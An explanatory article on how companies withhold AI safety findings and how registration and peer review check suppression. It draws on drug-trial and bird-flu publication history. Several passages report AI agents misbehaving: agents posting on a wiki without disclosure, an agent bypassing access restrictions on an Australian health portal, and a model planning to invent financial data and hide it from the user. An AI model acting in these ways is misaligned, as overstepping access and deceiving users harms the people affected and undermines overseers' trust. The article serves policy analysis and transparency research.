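# Suppression of AI safety findings, and peer review and open publication as checks on it

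## How evidence about AI risk is produced and how it can be withheld

Suppression of AI safety findings means keeping evidence about an AI system's dangers from people who need it, because the evidence would harm the holder's interests. Those people include users, regulators and rival developers whose systems may have the same fault. The holder is usually the company that built the system, although it can also be a government or a research funder. Science's long-standing checks on such concealment are open publication and peer review, in which independent experts assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Both work only on findings that someone has chosen to write up, which is a serious limit for AI because so much of the evidence originates inside companies.

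### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test these models during training, for instance to see whether a model can break into a computer system or will deceive the person instructing it. They also log what their models do, and staff can later search the logs for incidents that nobody noticed at the time. Staff researchers run longer studies, some of which become papers. Developers also commission outside evaluators to test their models or examine their safety practices. Academics study the products too, generally from outside the company and after release.

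Of these groups, only academics can start without the company's cooperation, and even they need an account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) described how companies could suspend researchers whose safety tests broke the terms of service, and how admission to special access programmes could depend on personal connections. Social media research suggests how restrictive such terms can be. The platform X told some researchers to delete all the data they held or pay $42,000 a month, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how technology companies shape research on their own products.

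The developer often holds the only copy of the remaining evidence. For example, *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a chatbot's medical guidance harms someone, no record exists outside the platform and the user has no channel for reporting it. Outsiders have even less evidence about models the public cannot use. In November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios about unreleased models that beat every released system in mathematics, science and AI research but were harder to control in internal tests, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use their most capable models in-house to automate their own research,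 with limited external oversight. Academics cannot test models that only employees can reach, so the companies or evaluators under contract to them must check the safety claims, an arrangement that *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) criticizes.

Outsiders occasionally publish evidence of a problem before the company does. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser) had made about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. A day later, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers could reconstruct the pages because OpenAI did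 not run the wiki, whereas only OpenAI would have had the edit history if the agents had written to an internal server.

### How findings reach the public

Findings can reach the public by several routes, which differ in how much outside scrutiny a finding gets before publication. System cards, the reports developers publish with their models on tests, risks and safeguards, get among the least. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many people still use the older name "model card". The developer chooses and runs the tests and writes up the results, and normally nobody outside the company reviews the text.

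A company post gets no more review than a system card, but it can cover things that don't belong in one. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI posted six reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, together with a framework for disclosing such incidents in future. One report described a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. As written, the framework has a low threshold for disclosure, since an incident need not have caused harm to qualify. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reported the company's statement that the six did not indicate how often such behaviour occurred. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the process a step in the right direction but "internal and voluntary" in NPR's *OpenAI flags new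 concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026).

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review, or without it. It usually describes the method in enough detail for other specialists to find mistakes, but by then the claims are already circulating. In an evaluator's report, the measurements come from someone other than the developer, though the contract between the two may determine what the evaluator can publish. A peer-reviewed paper gets the most scrutiny, because independent experts can demand changes or reject it, but they judge only what the authors send them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues observe that a company could analyse its data privately and see the result before deciding whether to begin the formal process that leads to a reviewed paper.

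This ranking reflects only the level of scrutiny, and a frank system card can still contain more bad news than a reviewed paper. The developer has a large say in whether a finding enters any of these routes. For that reason, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argued that transparency should begin with requiring industry to publish information about its systems, under clear standards that policymakers develop.

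### What counts as suppression

Suppression here means withholding a finding from people who need it because its release would hurt the holder. Four other situations look much the same from outside.

A developer may withhold a detail because publishing it would be dangerous. Suppose a developer discovers that its model will give working instructions for making a pathogen. The instructions are an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, and there is a good case for keeping them private. Disclosing that the safeguards failed is far less hazardous, so the developer would need a different reason to withhold that.

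Trade secrecy is harder to distinguish from suppression, because a company keeping a trade secret is also protecting its own interests. The two differ in what the company withholds. A training method is valuable to competitors whether or not the resulting model is dangerous, while a failed safety test matters mainly to the people exposed to the failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that companies sometimes have to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets and intellectual property. It adds that low transparency makes it harder for independent researchers and policymakers to study the systems, which is true even when the secrecy is justified.

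Evidence can also be withheld through delay. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending bypassed access restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address for security tips from the public. These dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament that November. The portal held aggregated statistics and no individual patient records, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian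 health portal*, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay in person to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Twelve weeks passed between the breach and the email, but for most of that time OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach either. For the last four weeks, OpenAI knew of a hole in a government server and had not told the people who ran it. The dates alone don't explain the wait. A review of that size takes time, and a company also has good reason to fear bad publicity. Some of the delay was the government's. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the Prime Minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI had sent it. The same messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready to.

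Finally, a company may never run a study, or may drop it halfway, which leaves no result for a whistleblower to leak. In April 2026 the journalist Jasmine Sun reported in the New York Times, citing several anonymous sources, that the OpenAI executive Chris Lehane had killed or sidelined research on subjects including the environmental impact of AI and the way ChatGPT steers users' career decisions. Lehane responded on the record that the company wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics" (quoted from Sun's article in Saunders, *AI Politics 13*). That could be an honest research priority or a way to avoid learning the results.

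Whole topics can be under-researched in the same way without anyone ordering it. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) sorted the 80 relevant safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Multi-agent safety, the study of risks from AI systems interacting with one another, was among the areas that had few or no papers and where they expected the companies' incentives to stay weak. Two years later, OpenAI's disclosure framework listed unapproved coordination between AI systems among the incidents it would cover. A shortage of papers on a subject is poor evidence of bad faith, since every research group neglects something, but it leaves the public knowing as little as if someone had withheld a result.

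### Mixed motives

A company can have several reasons for withholding the same evidence. Chat logs, the records of what people type into an AI product and what it answers, would be excellent evidence of harm. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the American digital-rights organisation CDT, gives several reasons why companies withhold them: the logs contain users' private information, competitors could use the outputs to copy the product, and the logs might reveal customers using it for unsavoury purposes. Withholding them can therefore protect both the public and the company's reputation. CDT thinks companies can overcome these obstacles by sharing information about usage in forms that do not expose individual users.

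*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) quotes a set of safety commitments by AI companies that calls for public transparency except where it would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society. A company can rely on that exception without saying whether its reason is safety or commercial secrecy. The commitments also ask companies to share more detailed information with trusted actors such as home governments, which gives outsiders something to check. A developer's claim that it kept a dangerous detail from the public for safety is believable if it gave the full finding to a regulator, but outsiders have very little evidence for judging that claim if nobody outside the company received the finding.

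### Four types of harmful information management

In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, a paper for a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Ezell and Bucknall classify what companies do to information about risk, drawing on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries. The practices they cover go beyond suppression to include research that a company steers from the start.

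Their first type is information generation, which means influencing what research is done and how. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* describes internal documents from 1959 to 1971 that show the sugar industry funding work on a vaccine against tooth decay and on enzymes that break up dental plaque, which drew attention away from eating less sugar. The choice of what to measure can similarly influence the results of a single study. When Twitter tested whether crowd-sourced fact-checks slowed misinformation, it measured the drop in engagement only after a note had appeared on a post. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that most of the sharing had already happened by then.

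Information visibility is control over who sees a result, both inside and outside the company. The standard example is drug companies concealing the results of clinical trials. OpenAI's silence about the wiki posts is, at least outwardly, another example, whatever the reason for it.

The third type, perceived credibility, concerns how much people trust the evidence they see. From the 1950s, Philip Morris and other cigarette makers used the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to produce science that deflected attention from the harms of smoking. In the 1980s they added the Center for Indoor Air Research to mislead the public about passive smoking. Such organisations were useful to the industry because they appeared independent. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* describes them as "purportedly independent".

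The last type is information acknowledgment, in which a company avoids or limits recognition of a risk. Tobacco companies denied the link between cigarettes and cancer and later the harms of passive smoking. A much milder form appears in corporate disclosures about AI. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined over 7,800 filings about AI on the form that companies use to notify American investors of significant events, and found around two-thirds overwhelmingly positive. A positive filing doesn't prove that the company knew of a problem and left it out, so this is weaker evidence than the tobacco record.

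It is debatable how much weight the historical parallels can bear. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed the literature on corporate influence over science and found eight sectors that had repeatedly engaged in it, which makes it hard to argue that AI companies would be immune to the incentive to do the same. But only evidence about a particular company can show whether it has acted on that incentive.

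### The instruments

The means of withholding are mostly ordinary legal and administrative tools, and nearly all of them have legitimate uses.

- A non-disclosure agreement is a contract that forbids revealing specified information. Scientists in the technology industry generally work under extensive ones, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues.
- A non-disparagement clause forbids criticising a company, even with information that is already public.
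- Pre-publication review is the right of an employer, sponsor or government to read a work before it appears and to change, delay or stop it.
- A redaction right is a contractual right to remove information from someone else's report before publication. It matters most for outside evaluators.
- Undisclosed funding leaves the finding in view but hides who paid for it. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who received its grants or fellowships, yet Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged the company's money. The comparison is rough, since it sets people against papers, and they put the gap down to lax norms in the field more than to deliberate hiding.
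- A sealed court record is a filing or exhibit that a judge has closed to the public. A company may have to hand over internal research in a lawsuit, and the seal can then keep it between the parties.

Outsiders can detect some kinds of withholding. A reader can see a blacked-out paragraph, and a court docket normally shows that a sealed document exists. But when an internal reviewer stops a paper, outsiders see no sign of it, which is why much of what is known about suppressed research comes from leaks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think the leaks from technology companies point to a much larger amount of suppressed work. That seems plausible, but nobody outside the companies can measure the amount.

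## Drug trials: contracts that blocked publication and the registers that followed

Researchers have managed to count unpublished studies in medicine, but not in the technology industry. They could do this because a drug company seeking approval in the United States must report all its relevant trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including those it would rather not publish. The FDA's files show how often trials of one class of drugs were not published in journals. An earlier dispute over a thyroid drug shows how a company could block a single paper.

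### The thyroid drug study

In 1987 Flint Laboratories approached Betty Dong, a pharmacy researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), about a study of its drug Synthroid. Synthroid is a brand of levothyroxine, a synthetic hormone for people whose thyroid gland makes too little of the natural one. It dominated a market worth $600 million a year, helped by the manufacturer's claim that rival versions were not bioequivalent, meaning that they did not deliver the same amount of hormone to the blood at the same rate. Dong must have seemed a safe choice, because she had recently published a letter reporting that the hormone content of competing products varied widely and naming Synthroid as one of the two she preferred. Rennie (1997), a deputy editor of the medical journal JAMA, wrote in its editorial *Thyroid Storm* that both sides expected the study to favor Synthroid.

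Dong, Hauck and colleagues (1997) gave Synthroid, another brand and two generics to 22 women with underactive thyroids. Each woman took each product for six weeks at her usual dose, in random order, and the main investigators did not know which one she was taking. By the FDA's general criteria for oral drugs, the four products were bioequivalent and patients could switch between them. By the end of 1990 Dong had sent the results to Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint.

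Under the contract that Dong had signed in 1988, the study's data was "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent from Flint Laboratories". She had taken this clause for routine wording. UCSF's rules forbade such a veto and gave sponsors at most 30 days to comment on a paper, plus 60 if they were applying for a patent. But until 1993 the university did not generally require a central office to check these contracts, and nobody caught the clause.

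Boots did not invoke it at first, but spent four years attacking the study. The company listed scores of supposed deficiencies, some of which were failures to do things the agreed protocol had never required. It sent its complaint to the chancellor, all the vice chancellors and several department heads. Two university investigations found only minor, easily corrected problems. When UCSF asked for specific ethical allegations that it could formally investigate, Boots did not respond.

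Dong and her colleagues submitted the paper to JAMA in April 1994. Five referees reviewed it, some of whom disclosed that they consulted for Boots, and the journal accepted a revised version that November. On 13 January 1995, twelve days before the publication date, Dong withdrew it. A university lawyer had earlier told her the clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but a new lawyer advised that it was binding and that UCSF would not defend the researchers if Boots sued. The financial stakes had also grown, because Boots was selling its drug business and Synthroid was its most important product. The German company BASF bought the business two months later for $1.4 billion and made it part of its subsidiary Knoll.

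Rennie sets out two readings of the contract. On the narrow reading, Dong had signed away her right to publish, against university rules, and had to accept that. On the broader one, the company had knowingly hired a university researcher whose job included publishing, so the clause contradicted the rest of the agreement. UCSF could have asked a judge to decide between them before anyone published. The plan was dropped, partly because the researchers feared a long court battle and having to defend themselves afterwards. Rennie doubts that the company would have sued, given the bad publicity, if the university had simply backed its staff. He may be right, but he was an editor who had lost a paper, and the university would have carried the risk.

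### How the study came out

With Dong's paper blocked, the company published her data itself. In July 1995 three employees of Boots, by then part of Knoll, published a 16-page reanalysis in a new journal where one of them was an associate editor. They did not acknowledge the people who had done the study, and they listed 18 "major study limitations". They agreed that the raw figures showed bioequivalence, but after subtracting each patient's starting hormone level, they concluded that the products were not therapeutically equivalent. Dong's team had rejected this correction, partly because it produced negative hormone values. In late 1995 the company's interpretation of the study was the only one in the medical literature.

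A *Wall Street Journal* investigation in April 1996, followed by pressure from the FDA, changed the outcome after peer review had made no difference. The FDA had already objected to a 1992 article by two Boots researchers that claimed an advantage for Synthroid after following healthy volunteers for 48 hours, although the hormone's half-life is more than seven days. Defending the article in July 1995, Knoll told the FDA that it knew of no study, published "or even conducted", with the better design that the question required, which was long-term treatment of patients with underactive thyroids and several measures of the effect. Dong's study had that design, and the company had held the results for more than four years. The same letter dismissed her work as worthless. In November 1996 the FDA concluded that Knoll had broken the law by misbranding Synthroid, and noted that the company had not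 disclosed Dong's results.

Later that month Knoll agreed to stop blocking the paper. JAMA published it on 16 April 1997, more than six years after the sponsor had received the results. Its content was unchanged from the proofs of two years earlier. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported the team's estimate that consumers would save $356 million a year if half of all levothyroxine prescriptions were for generics. Patients who had paid for the brand filed a class action. *Drug company agrees to pay $135 million to Synthroid users* (Grace, 1997) gives the settlement figure in its title, while The Nation wrote of an offer close to $100 million. Even the larger sum is well under half of the estimated savings for one year.

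Knoll never accepted that it had suppressed a sound result. Its president, Carter Eckert, told the *Wall Street Journal*: "I stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk." Correspondence from the FDA lists several of the company's objections, including that 17 patients lacked the two hormone tests the protocol required before enrolment, that the investigators had not controlled for food, and that tablet counts showed patients skipping doses. Some of the scientific concerns remained after the dispute ended. Rennie concedes that individual patients' levels of thyrotropin, the hormone doctors use to monitor treatment, differed even though average levels were similar across the products. In 2004 three professional societies questioned the method the FDA had used to approve many generics, according to *Impact of Switching Between Different Brands of Levothyroxine*.

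None of this justified the veto. A flawed study does less harm in print, where the sponsor can challenge it openly. JAMA published Knoll's criticisms beside the paper, along with a letter from the company apologising for the delay. The timing also weakens Knoll's account. Company staff had visited the site about three times a year and agreed the statistical methods in advance, but the campaign against the study began only after the results arrived.

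### Other ways a sponsor can stop a paper

Rennie calls the case extreme but cites surveys in which milder versions are fairly common. In a survey of 2,100 academics in the life sciences, almost 20% had delayed publishing results by more than six months. Of those, 28% said one purpose was to slow the spread of undesired results, which comes to about 5% of everyone surveyed. It is unclear from the survey whether the scientists or their sponsors had wanted the delay. In another survey, of research centres run jointly by universities and industry, 35% of signed agreements allowed the sponsor to delete information from a publication and 53% allowed it to delay one. Some AI companies' contracts with outside evaluators include redaction rights similar to this right to delete.

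Money can also discourage the people who might object. The American Thyroid Association received more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll. Its members debated whether to ask the company to let the paper appear, and narrowly voted not to. They had been unable to read the paper, and its senior author, a distinguished member, stayed away from the meeting partly because the contract barred him from discussing it. At the same meeting, however, the members voted to ask drug companies to drop clauses restricting publication. The company's money also complicated peer review, because Rennie had trouble finding thyroid experts without financial ties to Knoll to referee the paper.

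Some researchers break such agreements. Nancy Olivieri was running trials of a drug that removes excess iron from the body when she came to believe that it was losing its effect and might be endangering patients. She had signed a confidentiality agreement with the manufacturer, and the company tried to block her, but she presented her findings at a scientific meeting anyway. When Rennie contacted her for his editorial, she declined to speak, on her lawyer's advice, because she feared being sued.

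A sponsor that holds the data may not need a veto in the contract. During the 1990s researchers led by UCSF and Harvard ran a large trial of a compound meant to strengthen the immune response of people with HIV. UCSF (2000) announced that the compound had no effect on the progress of the disease. According to a further UCSF (2000) statement, the protocol assigned the analysis to the study team, but in January 2000 the company refused to hand over the final data set and then offered it in exchange for a veto over any publication. The team published in JAMA that November over the company's objections. In both UCSF disputes the researchers knew what the sponsor was withholding and could object publicly, but a trial run by a company's own staff may have nobody in that position.

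### Counting the missing trials

Selective publication means choosing which results to publish according to what they show. It is hard to measure because the unpublished studies are missing from the literature. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, avoided this problem by using the FDA's files. A company seeking approval for a drug must tell the agency in advance about every trial it intends to rely on, and must submit a protocol that fixes how it will collect and analyse the data. The agency's list of trials therefore does not depend on their results. After a trial, the company submits the results and the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse.

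Turner's team found 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. For the eight older drugs, they used paper copies of FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They then looked for a journal article on each trial by searching databases and reference lists and, finally, sending the manufacturer a certified letter. The FDA classed a trial as positive if the drug beat the placebo on the main outcome named in the protocol. The researchers added a "questionable" category for trials that failed on that outcome but did well on several secondary ones, and for trials that had not worked as tests of the drug.

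| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Questionable | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Negative | 3 | 5 | 16 | 24 |
| All trials | 40 | 11 | 23 | 74 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen 48 of them (94%) reported as positive. In the FDA's files, 51% of trials were positive. The 11 trials in the middle column had failed on their main outcome, but their articles emphasized a different, favourable result. Nine of the articles left out the main outcome altogether.

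The missing and recast trials also made the drugs look stronger than they were. Turner and colleagues measured this with the effect size, the difference between the average improvement on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual patients vary). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data on all 74 trials and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. Each of the 12 drugs still worked better than the placebo when the team pooled all its trials.

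For the published trials alone, the FDA's data gave an effect size of 0.37. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore raised the effect size from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way the articles presented the published trials then raised it to 0.41. The omission accounts for about three-fifths of the inflation.

Peer review could have corrected at most the smaller part. A referee with the original protocol could have noticed that an article emphasized the wrong outcome, but journals then did not usually give referees the protocol. No referee could have addressed the 23 trials that had no article. Even if all 37 papers on positive trials had been accurate and carefully reviewed, together they would still have misled readers.

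The study does not prove that companies hid the results. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether sponsors had failed to submit papers or journals had rejected them, and editors find negative trials less exciting. They also excluded articles that covered several trials, so they probably counted some trials as unpublished that such articles had reported. They did not examine side effects, where selective publication could do more direct harm. Still, they answer a common defence that some trials were too flawed to publish. The companies had ample money and followed international guidelines, and they owed the patients who had taken part a public reason for failing to publish.

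### How much outsiders can infer from silence

In theory, hiding a bad result should not work very well. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that if buyers know a seller has evidence about its product, they will take silence as a sign of bad news. Suppose five companies have drugs that score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for effectiveness, and each company knows its own score and can prove it but not fake it. If all of them stay silent, doctors can only assume the average score of 3 for each drug. The companies with a 4 and a 5 are then underrated, so they publish. Doctors now know that the silent companies have scores between 1 and 3, and assume a 2. The company with a 3 then publishes, which lowers the assumption to 1.5, so the company with a 2 publishes as well. Only the company with the worst drug has no reason to publish, and doctors can infer its score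 from its silence.

Doctors evidently did not reason like this about antidepressants. One explanation is that people are not that suspicious. Another comes from Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, who showed in 1985 that the argument fails when outsiders do not know whether the evidence exists. A company that never ran a trial is also silent, and it cannot prove that it has nothing to report. Outsiders therefore have to treat all silent companies alike, so a company with a bad result can hide among those with no result. The FDA knew that all 74 antidepressant trials existed, but a doctor could easily mistake an unpublished failure for a trial that had never happened.

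The difference can be large. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. A safety test flags 80% of dangerous systems and mistakenly flags 10% of safe ones. The developer publishes the result only if it is reassuring.

Imagine 1,000 such systems, of which 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. If outsiders know that every developer has run the test, a silent developer must have had its system flagged. The test flags 160 of the dangerous systems and 80 of the safe ones, so the probability that a silent developer's system is dangerous is

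160 / (160 + 80) ≈ 67%.

Now suppose that outsiders give only a 30% chance that a developer has run the test. Of the 1,000 systems, 300 go through it, 60 of them dangerous and 240 safe. The test flags 48 of the dangerous ones and 24 of the safe ones, and those developers say nothing. The developers of the 700 untested systems, 140 of them dangerous, say nothing either. The probability is now

(48 + 140) / (72 + 700) ≈ 24%.

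When a developer stays silent, the public's estimate of the chance that its system is dangerous rises only slightly, to 24%. A developer whose system has been flagged knows the chance is 67%, so publishing the result would lower public confidence by 43 percentage points. Only about one in eleven silent developers is hiding anything, so outsiders who accused them all would usually be wrong.

The public's suspicion also grows faster as outsiders become more certain that the test took place. If they put the chance of that at 50%, silence raises the probability of danger to 29%. At 90% the figure is 52%, and at certainty it is 67%. Outsiders therefore learn much less from silence when they have only a rumour that a company tests its products, or a general promise to do so, than when they have a definite record of a particular test.

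The example optimistically assumes that developers cannot falsify a result or quietly run different tests until one comes out well, and that outsiders know how accurate the test is. If a developer can choose which of many unannounced tests to publish, a reassuring result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

### Registration

Registering a study means publicly recording, before it starts, that it exists and what it will measure. This gives outsiders the knowledge that the doctors lacked. In the example, it moves them from the 24% case to the 67% case without anyone publishing a bad result. Registration also fixes the main outcome in advance, so readers can catch a company promoting a different one.

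Companies wanted their trials published in medical journals, and the journals used this to make registration nearly unavoidable. In its 2004 statement *Clinical Trial Registration*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals, including JAMA, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, would consider a trial only if its sponsor had registered it. Trials starting after 1 July 2005 had to be registered by the time they enrolled their first patients. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005. The register had to be free to the public, searchable and run by a non-profit body, and each entry had to give the hypothesis, the main and secondary outcomes, the target number of patients, the key dates and the source of funding.

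The rule works because companies must register trials before they know the results. A company wants to publish its successful trials in leading journals, but it can't tell at the start which ones will succeed, so it has to register them all to keep that option. The editors expected companies to object that registration would reveal their research plans to competitors, and replied that greater public confidence in research would make up for this. That is a fair argument for the industry as a whole, but greater public confidence does little for a company whose rival has just read its plan. Some researchers have proposed preregistration for AI safety studies, and AI developers could raise the same objection.

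The rule had gaps. It exempted the earliest trials, which mainly look at toxicity and at how the body handles a drug, and it bound only companies that wanted to publish in those journals. It also required them to register a trial but not to report its results. The United States closed some of these gaps with section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which legally required many trials to be registered and led to a requirement to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the government's public register. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that results are generally due within a year of the trial's primary completion date, roughly when the last data on the main outcome come in. The duty applies whatever the trial found and whether or not the drug reaches the market, though phase 1 trials, the earliest tests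 in people, are again exempt. Because companies post results directly, they cannot use a journal's lack of interest as a reason for withholding them.

### Did it work?

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the earlier comparison on four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The agency's files contained 30 trials with 13,747 patients, and again half were positive. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven were published as negative, six were not published, and two appeared only in a pooled article that reported a favourable overall result after changing the method for handling patients who dropped out. The share of negative trials published as negative was therefore 47%, up from 11% for the older drugs by the 2022 paper's count,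 which differs slightly from the earlier paper's.

The effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, a gap of 0.05, down from 0.10. The gap disappeared when the researchers compared only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. They found no sign of selective publication for the two newest drugs.

Turner and colleagues think that registration and the 2007 law probably played a major part. Registrations rose by 73% in the five months after the editors' announcement. But lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants in the same years might have pushed companies in the same direction without any new rules. The sample is also small, and five of the six unpublished trials concerned one drug, vilazodone, so a single company's habits can sway the result.

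Their list of trials gives more direct, though weak, evidence that registration made failures harder to hide. None of the six unpublished trials has a number in a public register, while all 22 trials with a number were published in some form, including the two in the pooled article. But the unregistered trials may simply be older, and two other trials without a number did appear in journals, one of them negative.

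Compliance with the duty to post results is patchier. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of studies that were highly likely to fall under the law and were past their deadline had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. It had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said that companies were "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" far too often. The 29.6% figure comes from the agency's internal analysis and does not show how many of the missing results were unfavourable. Some of the trials had public funding, and some results may have been held up by the register's quality checks. Foley & Lardner lists other reasons for missing the deadline, such as slow data cleaning and sponsors losing track of when results are due.

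The FDA has done little to enforce the law. The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, but the agency issued its first formal notice of noncompliance only in 2021 and had collected no fines by April 2026, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. Turner and colleagues put the uncollected fines at more than $5 billion by the time of their paper. They took that total from the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website that Oxford researchers say they built because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance.

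The few notices the FDA has sent seem to work. Acceleron Pharma, which received the first, had published its trial behind a paywall in 2019 but posted the data on the register only after the agency threatened a fine. Ocugen, warned in 2022 about a failed trial of an eye drug, complied within the 30-day deadline. The agency sent its latest letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

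When some developers post results late through neglect, it is harder to identify those that are hiding something. In the example of the 1,000 AI systems, suppose a register shows that every developer has run the test. Developers with flagged systems still post nothing, but now three in ten of those with reassuring results also neglect to post them. The number of systems without posted results grows from 240 to 468, of which 172 are dangerous, and the probability that such a system is dangerous falls from 67% to 37%. Penalising developers that are merely late would therefore also make it harder for others to hide bad results.

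## The bird flu papers: when withholding a finding is justified

Unlike the results of the thyroid drug trial, the findings in two papers submitted to leading journals in 2011 might have helped someone start an epidemic. The papers concerned H5N1, a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people and hardly ever passes between them. About 60% of the people known to have caught it had died, though the true death rate may be lower because that figure leaves out anyone who never saw a doctor.

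Until then, scientists did not know whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. Two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American agency for medical research, found that it could. Each team produced a modified virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier, who led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted his to *Nature*.

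### The request and the reversal

In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014) traces the dispute to the White House's national security staff, who saw the manuscripts and feared that publishing them would be a security risk. The health department then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. The government had set up this board of outside experts after the 2001 anthrax attacks, and Ehrlich, a retired judge, was a member.

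*One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that all 23 members of the NSABB voted in December 2011 to recommend cuts to both papers. Under the terms in NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the journals would print the general conclusion that H5N1 was more capable of spreading among mammals than experts had believed, but omit the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The recommendation was not binding. The researchers and journals agreed to it, but *Science* insisted on a written plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who needed them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

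The board reversed itself within four months. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts and officials to Geneva, where they favoured full publication. Fouchier and Kawaoka then clarified their results and revised their manuscripts, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions, provided that he made some scientific corrections and added nothing that would help someone build a more dangerous virus. The health secretary and NIH's director accepted the advice on 20 April. Kawaoka's paper appeared online in *Nature* on 2 May, and Fouchier's in *Science* in June.

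### The argument for secrecy

Unlike Boots, which had held back the Synthroid study's unwelcome conclusion, the board wanted the alarming conclusion published and only the methods withheld. Its members explained why in a January 2012 article, which appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They feared that someone could use the methods to cause a pandemic deadlier than the Spanish flu of 1918. They acknowledged that their recommendation was unprecedented in the life sciences, and that other scientists normally need a paper's methods to check it. But they thought that governments, once they knew a natural pandemic was possible, could start preparing for one without the methods.

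Another reason for caution with any hazardous finding is that a journal can print a missing section later but can't take back one it has already printed. When the danger is uncertain and very large, it makes sense to wait for better information.

The argument depends on three premises:

- The details would help an attacker do something that would otherwise be harder or impossible.
- The people defending against the threat can manage without the details.
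- Withholding the details would really keep them from attackers.

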